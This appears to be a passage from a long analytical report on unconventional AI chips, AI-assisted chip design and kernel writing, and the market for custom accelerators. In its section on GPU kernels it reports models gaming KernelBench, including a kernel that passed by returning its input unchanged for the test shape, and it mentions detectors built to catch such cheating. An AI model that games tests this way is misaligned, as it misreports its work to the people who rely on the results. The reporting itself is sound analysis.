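4. The second array multiplies these pulses by the stored values, and a counter converts the result to digital form.

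The scores stay analogue between the two arrays, which avoids the most resource-intensive conversions. However, the design requires a different model, in which the rule in step 3 replaces softmax, each stored number has only 3 bits, and each layer can look back only 1,024 tokens. The team adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to most of these restrictions. The adapted model matched the original after fewer than 3,000 rounds of further training, whereas a model trained from scratch took more than 13,000.

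The preprint estimated that attention would use up to 100,000 times less energy than on a GPU, with up to 100 times less delay. The study appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025. Paul Manea, who co-wrote it, gives a lower figure for the energy gain, up to 10,000-fold, in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026). The two energy figures differ tenfold, so they are rough estimates, and all of these figures come from simulated circuits.

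They also cover only attention, and the rest of the model could be too slow to keep up. In ordinary silicon, the capacitors lose most of their charge in about 5 milliseconds. To use all 1,024 stored tokens before they fade, the whole model would have to produce about 200,000 tokens a second, 12 times as many as the HC1. Gain cells made from newer oxide materials can hold a value for seconds, which would be long enough for a fast system, but factories have much less experience with these materials.

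### A model that tolerates noise

Noise is most harmful when one error leads to others. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and cannot change earlier words, so a wrong word early in a calculation leads to errors in what follows. A diffusion language model processes the whole passage in every round, so it can leave its lowest-confidence words until last.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested both kinds on a cluster of 16 analogue flash chips. The chips did the matrix multiplications of the linear layers and digital hardware did everything else. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

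| Model | Accuracy on digital hardware | Accuracy with analogue chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (left to right) | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 70.2% | 62.8% |

The model that performed better on digital hardware performed worse on analogue hardware. This is a rare measurement of the kind of reversal that Hooker's hardware lottery predicts. The two models were trained differently and received different prompts, but the team found the same pattern in smaller models that it matched more closely.

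Feng and colleagues also looked for the cause of the advantage. Fresh noise in each round did no less harm than the same noise throughout, which suggests that the many rounds don't simply average out the noise. But when they made a small model commit to a word in round 8 instead of at the start, later mismatches fell from 84% to 27%. Deferring decisions therefore seems to explain at least part of the advantage.

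Neither model is ready for analogue chips. LLaDA could tolerate a noise level of 0.09 before losing 2% of its performance, and Llama 0.03, but the test ran at 0.15. LLaDA also needed 256 rounds, so switching to it is worthwhile only if an analogue chip saves more time and energy than the extra rounds use.

### Computing with randomness

Some tasks need random numbers, and a probabilistic chip gets them from noise in its circuits. The start-up Extropic builds circuits that flip at random between 0 and 1. A voltage sets how often each circuit is 1, and wiring makes that probability depend on neighbouring circuits. A grid of these circuits produces random patterns as it runs, with the statistics that the connections encode.

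Extropic's 2025 paper proposes a chain of such grids, each removing some of the noise from an image. It estimates that a chip built this way would match GPU-based image generators on a simple test using about 1/10,000 of the energy. The company had built the random-bit circuit but only simulated the full chip. The test images were tiny pictures of clothing, and GPUs are inefficient at such small jobs. The estimate is a reason to try a larger model, but it is little evidence of how well one would work.

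Normal Computing uses electrical noise to invert matrices. Its prototype, which it described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, connects eight oscillating circuits on a board. Noise makes their voltages fluctuate, and the connections make some of them fluctuate together. Once the system settles, these correlations form a matrix proportional to the inverse of the one that the connections represent, so measuring the voltages repeatedly gives an estimate of the inverse. High precision can be a problem, because ten times the precision takes about 100 times as many measurements. Running a transformer doesn't involve matrix inversion, so the method would help mainly with other algorithms, including some for training.

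### Light and spikes

A photonic chip represents numbers by the brightness of light. A component that dims a beam multiplies its input by a weight, and a detector that collects several beams adds them up. Passing light through the chip uses little energy, but the weights and results are still stored in electronic memory, so the chip must convert signals from electrical to optical form and back.

Two companies described complete photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's ran the image network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. That is less efficient than the H100, a GPU already on sale, which reaches about 1.4 trillion per joule at its 16-bit peak. Lightelligence's processor, with more than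 16,000 optical components, completed a step in as little as 3 nanoseconds. Lightelligence demonstrated it on an optimisation problem in which each step must wait for the last, a task that suits a chip with short delays better than running a language model does.

Neuromorphic chips have many small cores, each with its own memory. The cores exchange brief signals, called spikes, and work only when a signal arrives. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2. As in BitNet, the weights take only three values, so the model avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it achieved up to three times the throughput and half the energy use of transformers on a small GPU for portable devices. Halving the energy equals about two years of progress, and part of the saving may come from the model, which could also run on other chips.

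In a 2026 review, Patel and Singh judged photonic and neuromorphic chips promising but not ready for production at the scale of the largest models. Funding is less of an obstacle than it was when Hooker wrote about it in 2020. Unconventional AI, a start-up that plans to compute with the physical behaviour of circuits, as brains do, raised $475 million in its first funding round in 2025.

### What a 1,000-fold gain is worth

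Suppose a new circuit does one operation with 1,000 times less energy, and that operation used 60% of a system's energy. Of every 100 joules, the operation's 60 fall to 0.06 and the other 40 remain, so the system becomes 2.5 times as efficient. GPUs improve that much in less than three years at a fixed number format. By Amdahl's law, a 10,000-fold gain on the same operation would still leave the system 2.5 times as efficient. For a 100-fold gain overall, the new circuit would have to take over operations that use at least 99% of the energy.

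The hardwired design of Liu and colleagues has already reached this point. Its weight array uses 25% of each chip's power. Most of the rest goes to the on-chip memory for the KV cache (28%), the connection to HBM (20%) and the links between chips (16%). If the weight array used no power, the chip would be only 1.33 times as efficient as it is now.

The cap of 2.5 applies only if the work that uses the other 40 joules cannot move to the new circuit. A designer who is free to change the whole model can look for one in which nearly every step suits the circuit. If the work behind 38 of those 40 joules moved as well, the total would fall to 2.1 joules, a 48-fold gain with the same circuit. This is the strongest case for co-design, because neither a new chip nor a new model could achieve the gain alone. Leroux's team took a step in this direction by replacing softmax, and Extropic chose a model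 that consists almost entirely of random sampling.

The 48-fold gain would also shrink to less than 5-fold if the new model needed ten times as much work of every kind to give answers as good as the old one's. A fair test would therefore compare energy use at equal answer quality, including the energy used for memory, conversion and communication. The claims below use different baselines, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

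| Approach | Claimed gain | Evidence | Largest model run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired model, HC1 | 73 times the speed for one user | Finished chip, company's own tests | 8 billion weights | Each new model needs new chips |
| Hardwired model, Liu and colleagues | 1,047 times the energy efficiency | Circuit layout and simulation | 120 billion weights, simulated | Design cost for each model |
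| Analogue memory, IBM | 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about 4 times an H100's peak | Measured chip | 45 million weights | Noise and signal conversion |
| Analogue flash, Feng and colleagues | Diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise | Measured for linear layers only | 8 billion weights | Lost accuracy |
| Analogue attention, Leroux and colleagues | Up to 10,000 times less energy, for attention alone | Circuit simulation | GPT-2, simulated | Energy used by the rest of the model |
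| Probabilistic, Extropic | About 10,000 times less energy | Simulation and a small test circuit | Generator of tiny images | No large model that suits the chip |
| Thermodynamic, Normal Computing | None shown for a language model | Eight-cell prototype | Small matrices | Precision and scale |
| Photonic, Lightmatter | No energy gain over an H100 | Measured processor | BERT | Signal conversion and electronic memory |
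| Neuromorphic, Loihi 2 | 3 times the throughput, half the energy | Preliminary results | 370 million weights | Unproven at large scale |

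## AI systems that design chips and write low-level code

Engineers have tried few combinations of model and chip, partly because each attempt is slow and expensive. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that taking an advanced chip to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, costs over $400 million and occupies hundreds of people for 18 to 36 months. Programmers then have to write kernels for the chip. AI systems now do part of both jobs, and if they made this work much cheaper, designers could test ideas that are too expensive to test today. So far, AI has typically improved circuits in real chips by 5% to 15%. The larger reported gains come from software that started out slow or from designs that no factory has made.

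### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip arranges the large blocks of a chip, mostly memories. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a score:

1. The program places the blocks on a grid, one at a time.
2. A conventional method fits the small circuits around them.
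3. The program gets a better score if the wires are short and no area is too crowded.
4. It adjusts its choices and tries again, and it carries what it has learned over to new chips.

They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, usually did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that the original paper left out data and details that others needed to reproduce it.

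Google's team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's group had skipped the training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, and stopped training too soon. They also noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The reply gives good reasons the rebuilt version might do worse, but outsiders can't check the original claim, because the TPU blocks in Google's tests are secret.

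According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had helped lay out three generations of TPUs. By Google's own figures, the wires in the blocks it laid out were 3% to 6% shorter than in layouts by human experts. Even if Google is right on every disputed point, AlphaChip has only saved engineers' time and made chips slightly better.

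### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google reported three results that bear on hardware:

| Target | Gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini on TPUs | 23% faster on average | Timed on real TPUs, with half the matrix sizes kept out of the search |
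| Attention code for GPUs | 32% faster | Compared with the original on random inputs, then reviewed by experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a future TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | Verified to behave the same, then reviewed by TPU designers |

The faster matrix kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel's running time fell by about 19%, which implies it accounted for only about 5% of training. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it equals only about two weeks of improvement in computation per dollar. The circuit change mattered even less, because Google's ordinary design software found the same simplification at a later stage.

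### Kernels for GPUs

Some papers report much larger speedups for AI-written kernels, but often against a weak baseline. In KernelBench, a common test, a model has to write faster GPU versions of 250 PyTorch programs. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in the usual way of scoring it.

One fault is that PyTorch ran in a mode that doesn't use the tensor cores for 32-bit matrix multiplication. Programmers can switch them on with one line of code, so a generated kernel could look fast just by using them. The other fault is that the test inputs contained only numbers between 0 and 1, which models exploited. One task was to replace negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged when the input had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed because the input had no negative numbers, and it scored a 374-fold speedup.

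With the tensor cores on and a wider range of inputs, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, which was still the best of seven models. That average understates the models' usefulness, because a programmer would keep only the kernels that run faster than PyTorch, and GPT-5.5 produced one for roughly half the problems. The models also had to make their five attempts separately, without measuring a kernel and revising it. They date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones working as agents would probably do better.

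Reported gains are much larger for agents that can measure and revise their code. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such agents to write five kernels for Nvidia's B200 in a contest. The kernels ran 1.12, 1.62, 13.7, 18 and 29.7 times as fast as the versions the organisers supplied. The wide spread on one chip suggests that some of the supplied versions were poorly tuned, as many CPU programs were in early comparisons with GPUs. Kernels written with expert guidance also beat those that agents wrote alone.

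Cheating has become common enough that developers guard against it during training. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system that automatically analyses each kernel's code, then uses a second model to look for known ways of cheating.

### Kernels for a new chip

AI-written kernels could matter most on chips that have little software. Golden and colleagues found that immature software was a main obstacle to using specialised chips. OpenAI designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, and used its own models to write test software when the first chips came back from the factory in May 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), one attention program went from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours.

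The almost 290-fold speedup mainly reflects how slow the first version was, but the final figure is impressive. For comparison, FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of peak speed on Nvidia's B200, after specialists had spent years working on earlier versions. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, and OpenAI's engineers know their own chip better than any outsider.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, for selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by OpenAI's own specialists. With AI help, the team also got good performance within two months from three open models it had not originally planned for.

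If other companies can do the same, new chips will lose much of their software disadvantage. This gain comes only once for each chip, because a program already at 89% of the limit can become at most 1.12 times as fast. Better software would still make unusual hardware easier to judge, because poor software would be less likely to be the cause of a poor result.

### Better circuits in real chips

AI also redesigned some of Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware reports from OpenAI's conference talk that one 16-bit multiplier improved by 56% over a human design and a 4-bit circuit by 21%. But the matrix unit as a whole shrank by only 10%. OpenAI later reported a saving of about 13% for the vector unit, which handles steps other than matrix multiplication, and says the changes work on the manufactured chip. If arithmetic took up 39% of the silicon, as on Google's second TPU, savings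 of 10% to 13% would free 4% to 5% of the chip.

The work with AMD is a harder test because it started from a commercial GPU that engineers had already tuned heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area on parts of AMD's flagship GPU, and under 10% on parts of its next CPU. The model rewrote the code that describes each circuit, and software from Synopsys checked that the new version behaved the same. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

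OpenAI describes the GPU result as about a year of progress in less than five months. The efficiency of AI chips at 16-bit precision improves by 40% a year, and at that rate a 14% gain is equivalent to just under five months of progress. Both statements can be true, because the 40% includes gains from better transistors and OpenAI is presumably counting only gains from circuit design.

If AI could keep finding 14% improvements every five months, circuit design alone would improve chips by 37% a year. That lasting rise in the rate of progress would be worth far more than the first 14%. But Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that gains from optimising a settled design tend not to recur, so AI will probably find less on a second pass over the same circuits. AMD's next few generations of chips should show whether the gains shrink.

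Jalapeño as a whole improved more than its circuits did. On three open models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated power as Nvidia's Blackwell chips at peak throughput, which is equivalent to one to two years of progress. OpenAI also reports a 104-fold lead on DeepSeek R1, but that figure applies at 169 tokens a second for each user, the top speed of Nvidia's GB300, at which the GB300 can serve very few users. People chose Jalapeño's architecture, and OpenAI credits these gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together.

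### Agents that design whole processors

In several 2026 projects, agents did most or all of the detailed design, but the evidence for each comes from before manufacture.

| Design | Agents' working time | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a simple CPU | 12 hours | About as fast as a low-end Intel chip of 2011 | Layout and simulation |
| VerTQ, an attention accelerator | 80 hours | Stores the KV cache in 4.3 times less memory | Simulation and an FPGA layout |
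| Redwood, an AI accelerator | Under two weeks | 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia chip | Runs on an FPGA; efficiency is a projection |
| BLOOM, an improved CPU | Under a month | 2.34 times as fast as the original | FPGA simulation |
| Frostbite, a new kind of CPU | – | 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core | Tests before manufacture |

*Design Conductor* (2026) describes how an AI agent designed VerCore, a RISC-V CPU, from a 219-word request. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured it. Architect Labs, the maker of Redwood, had two people write the specification. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite's lead drops to 3.83-fold on programs that AI had not tuned for it.

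BLOOM has the most thorough tests. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) started from an open-source CPU core that researchers had worked on for more than a decade. In each round, agents examined different parts of the core and proposed a change to each, and another agent wrote the changes into the design. The system then simulated the new design running 128 excerpts from a standard set of programs and estimated its clock speed. The agents could not alter these tests. Each round took 41 hours.

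Some of the changes would have taken a human expert a while to find. One agent noticed that requests to external memory were queuing despite spare bandwidth. It found that separate parts of the cache were labelling their requests with the same number, which made the memory handle them one by one. Fixing the labels cut the time spent on these requests by 7% to 32%.

The results depended heavily on the optimisation target. When the agents were optimising only the work done per clock tick, one design did 74% more per tick but needed a clock 2.5 times slower, so it would have been 30% slower overall. Cui's team then made running time the target. The final core does 85% more work per tick with a 27% faster clock, and takes up a third more area.

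That clock speed applies to an old 130-nanometre process whose details are public. On a commercial 16-nanometre process, the new core's slowest path takes about 14% longer than the original's, which reduces the overall speedup from 2.34x to about 1.6x. Chip factories keep the details of modern processes secret, so the agents could not tune for one. The ideas also came from published research, and academic cores lag well behind commercial ones. BLOOM therefore shows that agents can catch up quickly, which is easier than improving on the best existing designs.

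### Searching for model and chip together

Agents have done less work on changing a model and a chip together, where the least explored combinations lie. VerTQ comes fairly close to this. Google announced TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache, on 24 March 2026, and by 7 May Krishna and colleagues had an accelerator design built around it, whereas hardware normally follows an algorithm by years. But TurboQuant was fixed before the agents started, and a lack of computers limited tests of the complete model to 64 tokens of context.

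*A3D* (2026) automates the steps from analysing an existing application to comparing possible accelerators for it. Architect Labs says its system does co-design, but has not explained how. A true joint search would change the neural network as well as the chip, and check whether the network's answers were still good. That means training many networks, and cheaper chip design does not reduce the computing required.

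### What stays slow and expensive

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome specifies that the nine months began with the first circuit code, after much of the planning was done. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the norm used to be 18 months to two years. AI was only part of the reason for the speed, since Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, according to Tom's Hardware. Google built its first TPU, a much simpler chip, in 15 months without help from AI.

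GPUs on the 32% trend improve 1.2- to 1.4-fold in 9 to 15 months, so if AI does save that much time, a challenger could succeed with a correspondingly smaller lead. Its designers also wouldn't have to predict future models as far ahead. But GPU makers can use the same tools, as AMD already does, which would cancel part of the advantage.

Cheaper design would lower the cost of entry much more. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip costs over $30 million. If the rest of the $400 million were eliminated, the remaining one-time cost would equal the price of about 900 H100s, compared with 15,000 for half a billion dollars. An unusual chip could then pay for itself with far fewer users, which would help the kinds of ideas Hooker thinks current hardware shuts out. This is the extreme case, because engineers still have to check the work, and Krishna and colleagues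 found that human review was the main bottleneck.

Mistakes also remain expensive, because a bug in a finished chip can require new masks and months more in the factory. In a 2026 Siemens survey, only 5% of respondents had a chip that worked without another manufacturing round, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*. The scientist in charge of the survey warned against blaming any single cause, but whatever AI tools the respondents were using had not solved the problem. Even Jalapeño went through a revision, which raised its performance per watt by up to 25%, a larger percentage than the AI-designed circuits saved in area.

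Better design software also can't increase the supply of HBM, which is scarce, or the capacity of the most advanced factories. A start-up with an excellent AI-designed chip would have to compete for both with Nvidia, which can pay more and order earlier.

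## What buyers have deployed

Nvidia's GPUs made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that chip companies shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's TPUs made up 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Chips built only for AI therefore already have a large share of the market. Buyers may choose them for their price or because they cannot get enough GPUs, so this share doesn't prove that they are better than GPUs. The available figures suggest that most of the saving from custom chips comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin.

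### Market share by four measures

To measure computing power in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. In the April to June figures, most of the remaining 12% came from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. AMD's chips are GPUs, so AI ASICs, which the industry usually calls custom chips, made up between 25% and 38% of the total.

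Other analysts count servers or chips. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, forecast in January that custom chips would be in 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 and GPUs in 69.7%. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts chip shipments for 2027 in 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, and the growth rates it gives imply the 2026 figures. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia’s AI chip supremacy* put Nvidia at 92% of the market in early 2026, which makes sense only as a share of sales.

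| Measure | Nvidia | Custom chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped, 2026 | 49% | 46% | Implied by DIGITIMES' forecast in 聯合新聞網 |
| Servers shipped, 2026 | 69.7% (all GPUs) | 27.8% | TrendForce |
| Computing power shipped, April to June 2026 | 62.5% | 25% to 38% | Epoch AI, in Hindustan Times |
| Sales, early 2026 | 92% | under 8% | The Indian Express |

Nvidia's share is lowest when measured by number of chips and highest when measured by sales, because its chips are more powerful and much more expensive than the average custom chip. Google also uses many of its TPUs itself, so they never appear as sales at a market price.

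Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70% of the market alongside the 27.8% for custom chips, but the two figures probably refer to different years. TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share at about 70% for 2025 and expected it to fall in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：2026年AI server出貨 將年增逾20%*. ServerNews' *TrendForce* reports that custom chips were in 20.9% of AI servers in 2025, so the 27.8% forecast for 2026 was a rise of about seven percentage points. In April, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) lowered that forecast slightly because Meta's own chips were late.

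Google's share has probably risen since June. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs between July and September. These were equivalent to two million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. If other companies' shipments grew at the industry's usual rate of 2.5-fold a year, Google's share rose to about 35%.

By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 73% of the world's capacity for serving AI agents but only 50% of its peak computing power, according to an Epoch AI index described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The seventh-generation TPU provided about 14% of the agent capacity. The index calculates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in the cache. It ignores how mature the software is, and in one test a GB300 achieved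 only about half its predicted output. Even so, a GPU leads in long-context inference, which depends heavily on memory and links between chips, where a specialised design could have had an advantage.

### The large buyers' chips

Google has used TPUs since 2015 and now sells them to others. In October 2025 Anthropic committed to up to a million TPUs, and it later arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Google split the eighth generation into two chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for low-latency inference. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the 8i is comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin or better. Tan has an interest in the comparison because he sells the chip,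 and even his account suggests only that the TPU has caught up with Nvidia.

Amazon's Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. By then, Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium chips, about half of them Trainium2s running for Anthropic at one site in Indiana. In July 2026, Amazon said its custom-chip business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year.

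Microsoft began using Maia 200, its second AI chip, in January 2026. It has announced a successor, Maia 300, which it plans to deploy on a large scale in 2027 and use as the main inference platform for its products. Meta uses hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, but it has said the chips do not replace Nvidia's GPUs.

OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño in June 2026, and Broadcom has begun shipping it. In January, OpenAI also agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras through 2028, much less than the ten gigawatts it plans with Broadcom. The smaller order is consistent with measurements of Cerebras's system, which is very fast for one user but less suited to serving many. According to Martindale (2026), *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, Anthropic is co-designing an inference chip, and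 Samsung is the reported manufacturer.

The companies' claims for these chips are mostly modest. The last column compares each claim with the trend in computation per dollar or, for Jalapeño, the trend in 16-bit efficiency.

| Chip | First shipped or deployed | Stated gain | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | About 4 times the price-performance of rented H100s | 5.0 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | Up to 1.4 times the price-performance of Trainium2 | 1.2 |
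| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 1.3 times the performance per dollar of Microsoft's best existing hardware | 0.9 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 2026 | 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt of Blackwell | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Only the TPU v6e stands out. Its gain is in Google's rental price, and it came out two years after the H100, so it is about three years ahead of the trend.

### The forecast of an explosion

In their 2018 Turing Award lecture, published as *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of novel computer architectures over the next decade, because general-purpose processors were improving more slowly.

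There are many new AI chips, but few companies sell or use them in large numbers. Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 AI accelerators, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all now have their own designs. In 2024 Google had 64% of custom AI server chips and Amazon had the other 36%, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei to account for 84% of all advanced AI chips in 2027.

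The chips that sell best have also become more alike. Google's Ironwood performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and Nvidia's B200 about 5,000 trillion, and both have 192 gigabytes of HBM. Ironwood uses large systolic arrays where the B200 uses tensor cores, and they connect to other chips differently, but both are built to multiply large matrices with stacks of HBM beside the processor. Many other designs were tried, and a good number have disappeared. Some of the more unusual ones, such as Cerebras's wafer, have survived in smaller markets or become part of other companies' products.

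### Chips that failed

Intel bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 to get a chip for training neural networks. It was slow to bring the chip to market, and in late 2019 it paid $2 billion for another start-up, Habana Labs. Within weeks it stopped developing Nervana's training chip in favour of Habana's Gaudi. Gaudi sold poorly. Intel dropped its target of just over $500 million in AI accelerator revenue for 2024 and blamed a change of software platform, according to Mreža's *Tržišni udjeli prihoda od AI-ja i podatkovnih centara (2021*.

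Graphcore, a British start-up, raised about $700 million for a chip with more than a thousand small cores that kept most of their data in on-chip memory. Its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million, and SoftBank bought the company in 2024. The small amount of fast memory probably became a bigger handicap as language models grew, and customers also had to leave CUDA to use the chip.

Large companies with guaranteed demand have failed too. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft designed its first chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and never ran production AI services on it at scale. The designers guessed wrong about the work the chip would have to do, which is the risk that the economic models describe. Maia 200 arrived about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for changes that made the design unstable in simulation.

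Tesla closed its Dojo project in August 2025. The project's D1 chip, a grid of 354 cores, was meant for training self-driving software. Elon Musk said that "all paths converged to AI6", a later Tesla chip, so a separate design no longer made sense. Tesla had the money and the engineers, but probably not enough training work of its own to justify two lines of chips.

These failures had different causes, and low peak speed did not obviously cause any of them. Most of the projects were late, had too few users, or were designed for models that soon went out of fashion. A good design is therefore not enough for success, and the failures are only weak evidence that the unusual designs were bad.

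### Paying less without computing better

Epoch AI's sales data help to separate the saving on Nvidia's margin from any gain in efficiency, since they list each chip's price, power rating and computing power. Dividing price and power by H100-equivalents gives the following figures:

| Chip | Price per H100-equivalent | Rated power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 700 watts |
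| AMD MI300X (a GPU) | $9,500 | 570 watts |
| Google TPU v5e | $13,600 | 1,130 watts |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,400 | 410 watts |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $5,900 | 740 watts |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $25,900 | 910 watts |

For the same peak computing power, Trainium2 costs Amazon about a quarter as much as an H100 but draws slightly more electricity. By the same measure, the TPU v5e costs about half as much as an H100 and draws 60% more electricity, so energy efficiency can't be why buyers chose either chip over the H100.

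The TPU v6e does 1.7 times as much computation per watt as the H100. That equals about a year and a half of progress at a fixed number format, and the TPU came out two years later, so its efficiency is no better than the trend. However, its hardware costs a sixth as much, so price alone can explain the fourfold gain in price-performance that Google claims. AMD's GPU is also cheaper, costing 60% less than an H100 for the same peak speed, even though it isn't an AI ASIC.

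These are peak speeds, and the power figures cover only the chip. The prices of the custom chips are what Google and Amazon pay suppliers such as Broadcom, so they exclude the cost of Google's and Amazon's own engineers. That cost is small per chip if the chip is successful. Epoch AI is fairly confident that Amazon shipped more than two million Trainium2s in 2024 and 2025, so a design cost of half a billion dollars would add at most $250 to each.

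Nvidia's production costs show how much room there is for such savings. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the company keeps about 80% of the chip's price, which implies a price of $32,000. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so buyers pay roughly $12,700 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia spends $2,500. If Nvidia accepted a margin of 50%, buyers would pay about $5,100 per H100-equivalent, less than for Trainium2.

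The processor makes up less than 15% of the B200's production cost. HBM costs $2,900 and packaging $1,100, and a custom chip needs both. A design that did the same work with no processor silicon would save less than $1,000, or 3% of the price customers pay. A specialised chip can still save money by getting more work out of each stack of memory or each watt, but making the arithmetic circuits smaller hardly matters to the buyer.

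### Estimates for whole systems

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, compare the total cost of owning complete systems, including networks, power and buildings. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such estimates to investors. They estimate that Google's cost for each Ironwood chip is 44% below that of a GB200, the Nvidia chip generation before the GB300, while Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% lower. By their estimate, Ironwood therefore gives Google 1.6 times the GB200's peak computing per dollar.

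An outside customer also pays Google's margin, which reduces the saving to about 30% against the GB200 and 41% against the GB300. In the November 2026 training results, Ironwood needed about 1.25 times as much chip time as the GB300 for the same work. Combined with the 41% saving, this means training on Ironwood would cost an outside customer about 26% less than training on the GB300. That is a 1.36-fold gain in performance per dollar, or 13 months of the trend, and is worth billions to a company the size of Anthropic. The gain comes from the TPU's lower price, since it did less work per chip.

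Patel and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that Anthropic's cost per useful calculation could be 52% lower on TPUs than on GB300s, a 2.1-fold gain. A factor of 1.6 comes from the lower price. The other factor of 1.3 assumes that Anthropic's engineers can use 40% of the TPU's peak speed, compared with a typical 30% on GPUs. That would be a real gain in efficiency, and it is plausible for a team with former Google compiler experts, but the November results don't support it.

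OpenAI is the clearest case of a buyer saving money without better hardware. According to Patel and colleagues, it cut the cost of its Nvidia computers by about 30% before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. They think Nvidia prefers investing in its large customers to cutting prices openly, which would lower its reported margins. The saving is as large as the one OpenAI expects from its own chip, so a company can recover the cost of developing a custom chip through discounts from Nvidia, even if it never deploys the chip.

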